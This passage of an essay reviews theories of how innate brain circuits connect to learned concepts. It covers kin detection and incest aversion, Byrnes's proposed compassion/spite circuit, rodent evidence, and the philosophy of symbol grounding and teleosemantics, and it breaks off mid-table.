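Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, looked for a second cue. A girl who is four when her brother is born can see their mother nursing and caring for him. Because she was born first, he has no equivalent evidence about her and has to rely on how long they live together. The study, which began at UCSB, had more than 600 participants, according to a news release from the university. The researchers compared each person's exposure to the two cues with how much they helped a sibling, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest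 was between other people.

People who had seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn tended to be helpful and strongly averse to incest, however long the two had lived together. Among those who had not, both helpfulness and aversion increased with the years spent in the same home. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the brain keeps a variable for relatedness, as Tooby and Cosmides had proposed in 2005. They think this variable, the *kinship index*, has a single value for each familiar person and affects both helping and sexual aversion.

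To use the stronger of the two cues, the girl has to recognise her mother before she can notice that her mother is caring for a baby. She must have learned to recognise her, presumably with the help of earlier cues such as feeding and touch. The kinship index could therefore depend on using one learned concept to identify another, much as the model uses hands to identify gaze.

The study relied on people's reports about their own families and couldn't control how they were raised. Israeli kibbutzim seemed to offer something closer to an experiment, since many raised unrelated children of similar ages together from infancy. In 1971, Joseph Shepher reported that only 14 of 2,769 marriages among people raised on kibbutzim were between members of the same peer group. None of these couples had spent all of their first six years together.

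But the marriage figures alone are weak evidence, because people can avoid marrying for reasons other than a lack of attraction. The peer groups were small and close in age, whereas women often married somewhat older men, and military service introduced young people to many potential partners from elsewhere. Two later studies disagree about what people felt. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai (2009) interviewed 60 adults from kibbutzim and found that attraction or indifference to their peers was much more common than aversion. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel (2012) reported that kibbutz peers who had lived together for longer felt more sexual aversion and more altruism towards each other.

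A form of arranged marriage in Taiwan provides better evidence. Families adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her with the boy she was to marry. Arthur Wolf compared thousands of these marriages with marriages between people who met as adults, and found that the couples raised together had fewer children and divorced more often. The marriages were least successful when the girl had joined the household before about age three. Adopted girls may also have been treated poorly and had low status, but it isn't obvious why that would harm the marriage of a girl adopted at age one more than that of a girl adopted at six.

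The Taiwanese results suggest a critical period, and Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, looked for one among ordinary siblings. As he had predicted, men less than about three years apart in age from their sister showed stronger aversion only if they had not seen their mother care for her as a newborn. This is consistent with both cues, though Luo called for tests in other cultures.

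Other results are more mixed. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of families with children from different relationships, found that relations between siblings depended more on living together than on genetic relatedness. But in *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, the number of years someone had lived with a same-sex sibling affected their disgust at incest, while years with an opposite-sex sibling did not. The sample was small, but this is the opposite of what Westermarck's theory would predict. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found that people's judgements closely followed genetic relatedness, but notes that its survey couldn't separate an evolved mechanism from cultural norms.

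### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, offers a general account of these cases in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), which he calls *correlation-guided proxy matching*. An innate circuit in the older part of the brain contains a rough version of a concept that the newer part will usually learn. At some stage of development, the two versions are active at much the same times, and this correlation lets the older circuit connect to the learned version. The connection then benefits from everything the newer part learns later.

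Cannell points out that the innate circuit can be much worse than the learned one, because it only has to distinguish its target from the other patterns in the brain at that time. His example is the newborn's face detector, which he thinks is little better than a smiley-face detector but still matches real faces more often than it matches anything else a baby sees.

Suppose the brain does this search by picking the neuron whose activity correlates most strongly with the innate circuit's. By the author's own calculation, after *T* independent observations, the best of *N* unrelated neurons will have a correlation of up to about √(2 ln *N*/*T*) by chance, so the correct neuron's correlation must be higher. With 1,000 observations, the chance correlation is about 0.16 for a cube of cortex with 200,000 neurons and 0.22 for the whole cortex with 16 billion. With 100 observations, these figures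 rise to about 0.49 and 0.69.

Searching the whole cortex is therefore not much harder than searching a small part of it, but having too few observations is a serious problem. A duckling that stares at its mother for an hour doesn't get thousands of independent observations, because each moment is much like the last. It would learn more if she moved around and sometimes went out of view. Too few observations are also a problem for a readout that combines many neurons, because it has more weights to set from the same experience.

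Proxy matching is close to Byrnes's account, in which the innate circuit's activity serves as the teaching signal. Cannell emphasizes timing more, saying that the match has to happen after the learned concept has formed but before the animal's surroundings become too varied for the cue to be reliable. He thinks proxy matching is probably evolution's general solution, which goes well beyond the evidence he gives. It fits imprinting well, but babies' preference for faces may only show that an innate circuit directs their gaze, and nobody has located the circuits that identify kin.

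### How the cues fail

Each cue fails when an animal grows up in circumstances that were rare among its ancestors. A gosling in a laboratory imprints on a boot because nothing more suitable is in view. The innate test can be loose because wild goslings rarely hatch near such misleading objects, and because a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, as with the mouse and the looming shadow.

With kin, the cue of growing up together can be accurate and still lead to the wrong result. The two children in a Taiwanese household did live together, but they weren't related. Brothers and sisters who grow up apart are related but lack this cue, and Cannell cites the absence of any sexual inhibition between them as a failure that proxy matching predicts. Telling them that they are related doesn't make up for the missing years together. The woman who is moved by a letter from an unknown half-brother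 must be reacting for some other reason, perhaps because of what she has learned to expect of brothers.

Under the hand model, a baby who spent her days watching a robot arm stack boxes might include the arm in her concept of a hand. She would also see plenty of real hands, so her concept would become too broad rather than attach to the wrong thing altogether. Imprinting is more likely to attach to the wrong thing because the bird settles on one object, often after a single day.

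### After the cue has gone

A mother goose looks much the same from one month to the next, but a baby sister's appearance changes as she grows. A readout that learned to respond to her newborn appearance and then stopped learning would gradually stop responding to her. If the pattern for her appearance rotated by one degree a day in the space of neural activity, the response of a fixed readout would fall to half after 60 days (cos 60° = 0.5) and to zero after 90.

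The readout could keep up by using its own output as a guide. Ullman and colleagues' model does something like this when it tracks a hand it has already recognised and learns the hand's new shapes. A brain that updated its readout this way every day would never be more than a degree out of date. But the method doesn't protect against gradual substitution. If something changed by a degree a day from a sister into a stranger, the readout would keep following it, because no cue would remain to correct it.

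Some reactions avoid this difficulty because their cue never disappears. Byrnes suggests how a small child might learn not to fear a particular adult. Innate detectors signal that an adult is present, which triggers fear by default. If the adult stays and plays, and nothing bad happens, the innate circuits reduce the fear, and a readout learns to predict safety around this person. At the next meeting, the innate circuits act on this prediction. Byrnes isn't sure that children work this way, but if they do, every later meeting can update the readout, including when someone it had classed as safe no longer is.

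Nothing comparable happens with a sibling, because people stop seeing their mother nurse a brother once he is weaned. The kinship index must therefore be linked to something that persists as he grows up. The best candidate is the cortex's concept of him as an individual, which experience updates as his face and voice change. The readout wouldn't need to learn anything new as long as the same neurons continued to represent him.

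This would be difficult if the neurons drift. At the rate Schoonover and colleagues measured in the mouse olfactory cortex, a brother who went abroad for a year would no longer activate the readout when he came home, so his sister's feelings about him would change. People don't seem to lose their aversion to incest that easily. The areas that store what we know about people may drift more slowly, or remembering an absent brother may be enough to retrain the readout, but no experiment has tested either possibility.

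## Social concepts, which no sense organ detects

Suppose Jun tells a man that Xiu thinks he is cute. The man might be delighted, but if Jun had named Fang instead, he might have been embarrassed. Byrnes uses this example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* to show why a rough map of the cortex isn't enough to explain social reactions. The man hears both remarks as ordinary speech and builds both thoughts from the same kinds of concepts, so a wire from any one region of the cortex would carry much the same signal in either case.

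A readout for spiders can learn from the sight of a spider, and a readout for siblings can learn when a girl sees her mother nursing her baby brother. But nothing people see or hear reliably marks when someone admires them, so a readout for "Xiu likes me" has no obvious teaching signal. A smile may be meant for somebody else, and many admirers show nothing.

Byrnes proposes that innate circuits detect feelings rather than admiration. They detect a person's own feelings first and then, through a sort of controlled mistake, other people's. He had a rough version of this idea by 2020 and developed it into a detailed circuit in 2024. The third version of his preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, came out in May 2026, and he still calls the proposal a sketch in the title.

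### Reading another person's feelings

Byrnes's example of a punch in the stomach, from *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, illustrates the controlled mistake. A readout that predicts cringing learns to respond to the cortical pattern for "my stomach is getting punched". The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlaps with that one, so watching someone else get punched should make the readout respond weakly.

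Byrnes calls this weak response a *transient empathetic simulation*. It lasts a fraction of a second and is involuntary, much as seeing a chair brings the concept of a chair to mind. Unlike empathy in the everyday sense, it need not make anyone kinder, and a man may enjoy noticing that his rival is miserable.

To use the response, an innate circuit must detect that the feeling belongs to someone else. Byrnes proposes that this happens in three stages.

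1. Innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and the way people walk all turn on a single signal, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.) A readout trained by this flag can later turn it on when the other person is absent. Byrnes guesses that the flag is in one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus.
2. The flag briefly withdraws attention from the person's own bodily state. Normally, what the cortex represents about bodily feelings has to match the signals coming from the body. Without this constraint, it settles on whatever fits the rest of the current thought, which is about the other person. If someone has learned from her own life that smiling goes with pleasure, seeing another person smile can now activate her concept of pleasure.
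3. A readout that learned from her own pleasure responds to this concept. Because the flag is on, the innate circuits treat the response as information about the other person.

The brain also has to distinguish a person's feelings from the feelings that person causes in others. Byrnes imagines a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One readout of physiological arousal (a racing heart and similar changes) uses what an employee sees, and learns to associate Zoe's approach with a stressful conversation. A second readout uses only the cortex's representation of bodily feelings, and learns the nearly trivial association between feeling aroused and being aroused. It responds when Zoe herself seems stressed, but not to the stress she causes.

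This method works only for feelings. The innate circuits have signals for pain, pleasure and arousal but not for saxophones, so if the employee imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, they can't use the information. Byrnes infers that social instincts can't respond directly to what another person sees or thinks, and he thinks this matches everyday experience.

### Compassion and spite

Byrnes's main example of an innate circuit that uses this information is the *compassion/spite circuit*. In the author's own simplified notation, it sends the cortex a reward of

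*r* = *f* × *a* × *k* × *p*.

Here *f* is 1 when the flag is on and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, negative for displeasure. *k* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. *a* is the brief jump in arousal on noticing the person, which Byrnes takes as a measure of how much seems to be at stake.

Suppose the scientist walks past a colleague reading a letter that rejects his grant application. Her brainstem detects a face and turns her eyes and attention towards it. The flag comes on, and for an instant her cortex stops tracking her own body. His expression and what she knows about grants activate her concept of disappointment, and the readout responds with *p* = −0.6. If he is a friend (*k* = 0.8) and the meeting is moderately important to her (*a* = 0.5), the reward is 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.24. She feels bad, and the thought of cheering him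 up brings some relief, so she offers to help with his next application.

If she hates him, *k* might be −0.8, which makes the reward +0.24. The same face now pleases her, and she may look for another chance to see it. His success would also annoy her, because a positive *p* would produce a negative reward.

Much depends on *k*, which Byrnes leaves mostly to other circuits. He suggests that someone gradually becomes a friend if thinking about them tends to coincide with reward, for whatever reason. For example, a hungry man could come to see someone who brings him food as a friend. A readout could attach the value to a particular individual, so the scientist could come to feel differently about a rival who withdrew his application. A fixed wire from her face area could not do this. But this moves part of the original problem into *k*, because the circuit explains how people come to have enemies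 less well than it explains why they enjoy an enemy's misery.

Compassion in this account also gives people a reason to look away. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that the scientist could end her discomfort by thinking about something else, deciding that her colleague is fine, or coming to see him as an enemy. He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. His partial answers are that anxiety keeps their attention on the problem, and that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

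### The wish to be admired

Byrnes originally expected that the wish to be admired would need its own circuit, which would somehow detect that another person's pleasure was about oneself. He now thinks the compassion/spite circuit is enough, because of when it is most active.

A colleague whose voice the scientist hears down the corridor may not know she is there. But if he looks her in the eye, turns to face her or walks up and says hello, he is almost certainly thinking about her. These events strongly activate her innate detectors, so her brain reads his feelings when they are likely to be about her. Over many such meetings, she is rewarded most reliably when he is pleased with her, so she learns to want his approval.

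On this account, no innate circuit detects admiration. The circuit would respond the same way if he met her eyes while enjoying the memory of his lunch. She learns to want admiration because other people's pleasure and their attention to her so often occur together.

*Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards according to whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about oneself.

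| | The other person is thinking about me | The other person is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval reward: I want them to like and admire me | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation reward: I want to pick fights with them | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer |

Secondhand praise adds a step. Suppose a student tells the scientist that a colleague in another country admired her paper. She can't see or hear the colleague, but a readout trained during earlier meetings can turn on the flag when she thinks of him. Her thought that he was impressed overlaps with her concept of pleasure, so the pleasure readout responds and the circuit issues a reward. If the student's remark was confusing and she realized only an hour later that it was a compliment, the circuit could issue the reward then.

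Byrnes insists that this is a real reward and not just a prediction of one. If it were only a prediction, she would gradually learn that no reward followed secondhand praise and stop caring about it, just as a readout that was always corrected would stop responding to imagined spiders.

The student is in the room too, and her face and voice also turn on the flag. If she is envious, the scientist's brain has two people's feelings to read and only one flag, a difficulty that Byrnes's diagrams don't resolve. Attention might alternate between the two people quickly enough to keep their feelings separate, but the theory then depends on timing that nobody has measured.

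Byrnes also uses the circuit to explain whose admiration matters to people. He now thinks the important factor is *a*, how much seems to be at stake, rather than whether they admire the other person, as he used to think. A boss's approval can therefore matter a lot to an employee who only mildly likes her. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

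Compassionate people don't seem to be equally keen on admiration, even though Byrnes attributes both traits to a single circuit. He explains the difference by what triggers the circuit. Someone who reacts weakly to a distant voice but strongly to eye contact will get most of her training when others are thinking about her, so she will care more about admiration than about other people's happiness in general. He suggests the opposite for many autistic people, who may notice others readily but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. His theory also predicts that people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care relatively more about status, but he says he hasn't checked this.

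Byrnes sketches a parallel circuit for the wish to be feared, in which signs of another person's fear or submission produce a reward. As drawn, the circuit would also reward a man for watching his friend give in to a bully who was threatening them both. He would fix this by turning the circuit off whenever the man himself is afraid.

### Laughter and attraction

Byrnes applies the same approach to laughter in *A Theory of Laughter* (2023). He thinks people laugh when their innate circuits receive some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and evidence that the situation is social. A child being chased by her father has all three. She can't tickle herself because her own touch doesn't startle her, and she would scream if a stranger tickled her against her will.

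This fits an older view, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, that humour evolved from the mock fights of apes. Laughter would then signal that a fight is only play, like a dog's play bow or the ultrasonic chirps of tickled rats. It also helps explain why so much laughter has little to do with jokes. When Robert Provine's assistants listened to conversations in public places, they found only 10–20% of the remarks just before a laugh even remotely funny.

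The genome can't refer to a learned concept directly, but the concept can still have an effect through readouts such as heart rate, which an awkward topic can raise just as a swarm of bees can. Puns are harder to explain because they seem safe. Byrnes counts confusion and surprise as sources of arousal, which may account for puns but also makes his theory harder to refute. He concedes that a critic could fairly accuse him of special pleading, and he can't name the neurons involved.

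*Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers (3 hypotheses)* (2025) is more tentative. Byrnes offers two explanations of attraction to someone's appearance. The brainstem might have innate detectors for certain shapes, or the brain might use its representation of its own body to simulate the other person's, so that innate circuits could estimate that person's size and build. He admits he is hazy on the details of the second explanation.

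Byrnes's third hypothesis is that a jump in arousal on noticing someone can cause sexual attraction, particularly in women. Fame and power have no characteristic appearance, but a woman who has learned that a man could change her life will feel that a lot is at stake when he walks in. The innate circuit would need only the arousal and its timing, so it wouldn't have to detect status. He suggests that tall men cause attraction in a similar way, because people instinctively react to size.

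Byrnes supports this with an anecdote from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who mistook her flushed face and fluttering stomach on a date for attraction, then spent a week in bed with flu. One anecdote can't show that arousal causes attraction, let alone that it does so mainly in women, though Byrnes calls it crystal-clear evidence. In a well-known 1974 experiment, Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron reported the effect in men, who were more likely to phone a female interviewer if they had met her on a high, swaying bridge than on a low, solid one. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and without studying the literature, and he asks women in particular to correct him.

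### What rodents can show

Experiments on rodents provide good evidence that the hypothalamus contains innate circuits for social behaviour. In 2011, Dayu Lin and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice, which then attacked females and even an inflated glove. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found that destroying certain neurons in the medial preoptic area impaired parental care. When they activated the same neurons in males that would normally attack pups, the males groomed the pups instead.

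These areas belong to a larger group that Sarah Newman named the *social behavior network* in 1999. *Tourette Syndrome as a Disorder of the Social Decision Making Network* lists its members, which include several parts of the hypothalamus, the periaqueductal grey, the lateral septum and the medial amygdala. The members are densely interconnected and respond to sex hormones. Byrnes recommends a 2023 review by Mei and colleagues, *Hypothalamic Control of Innate Social Behaviors*, as further support for his view that social instincts belong in the Steering Subsystem.

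In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, a study from Dulac's laboratory, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report that the hypothalamus regulates the need for company. The word "homeostasis" implies a comparison with hunger, in which going without food increases the drive to get it. In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) report that a short period alone affects hypothalamic neurons in mice, although the effect on behaviour depends on sex and context.

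However, a mouse can often identify its companions by smell. According to *Transcriptionally defined amygdala subpopulations play distinct roles in innate social behaviors*, signals from an organ that specialises in detecting pheromones go mainly to the medial amygdala. The receptors and their connections are in predictable places, so wiring these circuits doesn't involve a difficulty like that of finding "Xiu likes me". The pathway is slightly awkward for Byrnes because, like part of the looming pathway, it runs through the amygdala. The same paper notes that mice can mate, fight and care for pups without learning how, though they get better with practice.

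Experiments on helping come closer to the theory. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats would free a trapped stranger of their own strain but usually not one of another strain, unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. This looks like a friend-or-enemy value that experience can change. But Byrnes acknowledges that the rats may simply find certain squeaks rewarding or unpleasant, in which case they wouldn't need to simulate anything. He also found no evidence that rats go out of their way to hurt rats they dislike, apart from stereotyped threats and attacks.

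Tania Singer and colleagues (2006) had volunteers play a money game with people who played either fairly or unfairly, then scanned the volunteers as they watched those people receive painful shocks. When an unfair player was in pain, men showed less activity in areas associated with empathy and more in areas associated with reward, and the increase was larger in men who wanted revenge. A change in the sign of *k* should produce roughly this pattern. But the study doesn't show where the sign changes, and the effect was much weaker in women. Ordinary brain scans can't easily show activity in the human hypothalamus, which is small and deep, so nobody has yet tested whether it contains the proposed circuit.

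### Could learning remove the signal?

Byrnes himself makes the most serious objection. His *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) criticises Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), which argues that empathy arises without any special mechanism. Millidge claims that the cortex represents "I am happy" and "he is happy" in similar ways, so a reward prediction learned for one will also apply to the other.

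Byrnes replies that tofu and feta look similar too, but adults don't like one just because they like the other. The first bite of feta corrects any mistake. A child who enjoys hugs might briefly be pleased to see someone else get one, but she doesn't feel that hug, so her brain will soon learn the difference. Byrnes accepts that the concepts continue to overlap, but he denies that the overlap can keep motivating people unless something prevents this correction.

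Suppose a pleasure readout follows the learning rule described earlier and has three inputs, for the concept of pleasure, for oneself and for another person (the numbers here are the author's own). One's own pleasure is (1, 1, 0), with a teaching signal of 1, and another person's is (1, 0, 1), with a teaching signal of 0. If the readout starts with zero weights and learns from both, its weights will settle at 1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and it will not respond to the other person's pleasure. If it learns only from its owner's pleasure, the weights will settle at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and it will respond to the other person's pleasure at half strength.

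Byrnes therefore proposes that the readout stops learning while attention is away from the body. This would solve the problem, and brains do adjust how fast they learn. But nobody has observed this pause, and without it the rest of the circuit would stop working early in childhood.

The brain might also confuse its own feelings with other people's. If the scientist stubs her toe while looking at a friend, the circuit could register her pain as his. Withdrawing attention is supposed to prevent this, and the flag is supposed to separate a simulation from the feelings she has when she imagines her own plans. People do make such errors. Giorgia Silani and colleagues (2013) found that volunteers who were touching something pleasant underestimated how unpleasant another person's experience was. This would fit an imperfect separation, but theories without a flag could explain it too.

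A reader raised the opposite worry, that thinking "she's happy" is too unlike being happy for a readout to respond to both. Byrnes replied that thinking about someone else juggling also differs from juggling oneself, but the two must share something, or people couldn't apply what they know about one to the other. The reader also suggested that facial expressions might supply the missing signal directly. Byrnes doubts it, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

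### Could people simply learn to want approval?

A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* proposed a simpler explanation. Young humans can't look after themselves, and a smiling parent is more likely to feed them, so they could learn to value other people's happiness without any special circuit. Byrnes replied that people drop many habits when circumstances change. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him as a child, but he started without hesitation as soon as he was old enough. If the commenter's explanation were right, his concern for his parents' happiness should have disappeared in the same way once he could support himself.

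This is a good reply to the claim that childhood dependence is enough. It works less well for the wish to be admired, because admiration stays useful throughout adult life, so someone who learned to want it as a child would never need to unlearn that. Byrnes has other reasons to think this wish is innate. Young children crave admiration even when it brings them no obvious benefit, the wish seems to exist in every culture, and some psychopaths appear to lack it. He would also be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more.

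None of these points settles whether the reward for other people's pleasure is innate or learned. Children get a lot from adults who are pleased with them, so they could learn to value that pleasure. People could also learn that the approval of famous people is valuable, then apply this rule to cases where it isn't. The strong reaction to useless praise hints at an innate reward, but a well-practised learned one would look much the same from outside.

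### Confidence and possible tests

Byrnes says his confidence falls as *Neuroscience of human social instincts* goes on. He considers the two subsystems "rock-solid" and is similarly sure of the innate detectors and the readouts. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the simulations. The specific circuits for compassion, admiration and fear are speculative, and he calls them oversimplified at best. He argues for simulations partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts, but there may be alternatives he hasn't considered.

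The flag is probably the easiest part to look for. Byrnes suggests finding an innate detector for members of the same species, such as one for faces, and then studying each group of cells it connects to. The right group should respond to the sight, sound and smell of another animal and, after training, to a cue that a companion is about to appear. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would speed up the search, and Byrnes expects one within years rather than decades.

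Researchers could then look for the pause in learning. Maria Carrillo and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons in the rat anterior cingulate cortex that responded both to the rat's own pain and to the sight of another rat receiving shocks. Byrnes guesses that the readout he needs is in or near this area. If he is right, the response to another rat's pain should persist through hundreds of occasions when the observer is unharmed. If researchers then kept the observer's attention on its own body, for example with a mild itch, the readout should start to learn from these occasions, and the response should fade.

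Silencing the flag would test whether one circuit produces both motives. If it does, a rat with the flag silenced should stop freeing trapped companions and stop working for signs that another rat is pleased with it, but should still eat, flee and recognise its cage-mates. If only the helping disappeared, Byrnes's account would need a second circuit to explain the desire for approval.

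## What an innate state is about: symbol grounding and teleosemantics

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a symbol can mean something to the system that uses it. His example was a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. She could look up a word, then the words in its definition, and continue forever without learning what any of them meant. He thought that learning Chinese as a second language this way might be possible, though difficult, because the learner could rely on her first language and her knowledge of the world, as people do when they decipher ancient scripts.

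Harnad was arguing against the theory that thinking is manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle had imagined following such rules to answer questions in Chinese, which he didn't know. Chinese readers would find his answers sensible, but he would understand neither the questions nor the answers. Harnad concluded that the symbols in such a system have meaning only for the people who interpret them, like the words in a book. The *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

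### Two problems with one name

Byrnes borrowed the name for a different problem. The scientist's concept "colleague" already means something, because it came from her dealings with colleagues and helps her recognise them and predict what they will do. But her hypothalamus cannot identify which pattern of firing represents "colleague". Harnad asks how a pattern comes to mean anything, and a complete answer could still leave open Byrnes's question of how a fixed circuit can find a pattern that already has a meaning.

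In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes requires the innate circuits to ground a concept only well enough to determine which social instincts it should trigger. His circuit is in much the same position as a man who speaks no Chinese at a dinner where everyone else does, and who wants to know when the others are talking about him. Their words already have meanings, and he doesn't need to learn the language. If people tend to glance at him when they say certain things, he can learn to listen for those sounds.

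In Harnad's own solution, people first form *iconic representations*, which are inner copies of what they sense, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing these copies, a child can judge how alike two horses look. But she can't use them to decide whether something is a horse, because there are too many possible images and they blend into one another. For that she needs a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from whatever she might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples if it received feedback about what the examples are called. Once the child has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, she can combine them. If she knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she could recognise one the first time she sees it.

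Harnad accepted that some categorical representations may be innate, but he thought most must be learned because evolution could hardly anticipate every category people would need. This is close to Byrnes's view of the cortex, and the feedback about names serves the same function as the teaching signal for a readout. Harnad didn't think detecting something was enough for meaning. A response that reliably occurs when a horse is present belongs to what he called an "inert taxonomy" until it can combine with other symbols to form statements such as "this is a horse". By this standard, the signal from an innate spider detector doesn't mean anything.

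### Has anyone solved Harnad's problem?

Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and rejected all of them. They think a solution must show how an artificial agent could develop the meanings of its symbols from nothing. The agent may have sensors, computing power and learning procedures, but nobody may build meanings into it or supply them from outside. They call this requirement the *zero semantical commitment condition*.

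To test Harnad's solution, they imagine a machine called PERC that gets its input from a video camera and is supposed to form the category "quadruped animal". If its neural network learns from labelled examples, the meanings come from the people who chose the examples and labels. If it learns without labels, it still needs built-in biases and feature detectors, and somebody has to check whether the groups it finds make sense. They argue that either way, PERC has had help with grounding its symbols, which it was supposed to do alone.

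In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) agrees that help from people can make a success worthless. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner, but its designers had worked out in advance how it would identify a pyramid and what would count as big. Steels also excludes robots that learn words from examples people selected. He thinks researchers have solved the symbol grounding problem because artificial agents can now create their own concepts and words. His main evidence is that these agents become more successful at guessing games about colours.

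Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, is not satisfied with either verdict. He points out that Steels's agents succeed by a standard that came from their programmers. But he thinks nothing could meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition. A symbol has a meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it, which requires a system with goals. Their condition seems to rule out evolved goals as well as programmed ones.

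The condition may be reasonable for someone asking whether meaning can arise from nothing, but animals never start from nothing. The innate detectors, rewards and teaching signals that Byrnes's account depends on would probably all violate it. Müller's point about goals is more helpful, because it suggests how an innate signal could be right or wrong before the animal has learned anything. If natural selection has given a circuit a function, the circuit can fail to perform it. Müller adds that having goals isn't enough for meaning, since plants have goals of a sort without representing anything.

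### How a signal can be wrong

According to the *crude causal theory*, a signal represents whatever causes it. This theory can't explain mistakes. A centipede can set off the spider detector, so the signal would mean "spider or centipede", and the alarm would be correct. Karen Neander's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If everything that causes the thought "cat" is part of what the thought means, nobody can mistake something else for a cat.

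*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain such errors by appealing to functions. Most of these theories take a trait's function to be what natural selection favoured it for doing. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is its function. A heart that has stopped still has this function, which is why we can say that something is wrong with it. It has the function whether or not anyone designed it or wants it to work.

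Functions can also change. A penguin's flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Others count selection within one animal's life, including some forms of learning, because otherwise a learned state might have no function and therefore no content.

The standard test case is the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and usually catches food. A signal in its brain triggers the snap, and philosophers disagree about whether the signal means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing".

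### Five theories of content

Fred Dretske based his theory on *indication*. A signal R indicates a condition C if, in the circumstances, the probability of C given R is 1. While only people ring doorbells, a ring indicates that somebody is at the door. If squirrels began to ring doorbells too, a ring would no longer indicate that. Roughly, Dretske thought that R represents C if evolution or learning gave R control over some movement because R indicated C. If circumstances later change, R can occur without C and so be wrong.

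Dretske noticed that it is hard to say what the tiny magnets inside some marine bacteria indicate. The Earth's magnetic field guides these bacteria down into the low-oxygen sediment they need, but a bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. This is an error if the function of their magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986, Dretske suggested that an animal's signals have a definite content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because there would then be no fixed list of cues for the signal to be about instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems to rule out innate perception, and that by 1988 he required such learning only for contents that explain behaviour.

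Ruth Millikan starts from whatever uses the signal, which she calls its *consumer*. For the frog's signal, this is the system that catches prey. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the signal means that there is frog food there. In general, a signal's content is the condition that had to hold for its consumer to do what natural selection favoured it for. The signal doesn't have to be reliable. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover, and the slap can mean danger even if false alarms are common.

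Neander starts from the system that produces the signal and asks what it has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, and natural selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. She therefore thinks the signal means roughly "something small, dark and moving". The response evolved because such things were often food, but being food isn't part of what the signal represents.

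David Papineau starts with desires, and thinks the content of a desire is the result that natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it for producing. A belief is true if the actions it leads to would satisfy the desire behind them. Suppose someone wants food and goes to the fridge. She will get food only if there is some in the fridge, so she believes that there is food in the fridge. Papineau thinks that content may be indefinite in an animal that doesn't have separate beliefs and desires, and a frog may be such an animal.

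Shea (2013), in *Inherited Representations are Read in Development*, combines what a signal correlates with and what its consumer needs. He has four conditions for a signal R to have the content C:

- A consumer responds differently to different signals, and each response has its own evolved function.
- C is more likely when R is present, so that P(C | R) > P(C).
- This correlation is part of the evolutionary explanation of why the system exists.
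- C is the specific condition that made the response to R successful.

His example is the honeybee's dance. Suppose three vertical waggles send other bees 250 metres in the direction of the sun. Nectar is more likely to be at that spot when a bee does this dance, and the flight is useful only if nectar is there, so the dance represents that there is nectar at that spot.

### The same mistakes under each theory

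The theories differ on whether an animal has made a mistake. In this table, only the claims about the frog under Millikan's, Neander's and Papineau's theories come directly from the philosophers' discussions. The rest is the author's own application of the theories.

| Theory | A frog snaps at a dark pellet | A centipede sets off the spider detector | A gosling's readout responds to a boot | A readout responds to talk of a harmless centipede |
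|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Unclear | Probably correct | Correct, if learning gave the readout its function | Correct, if the readout's function is to predict the detector |
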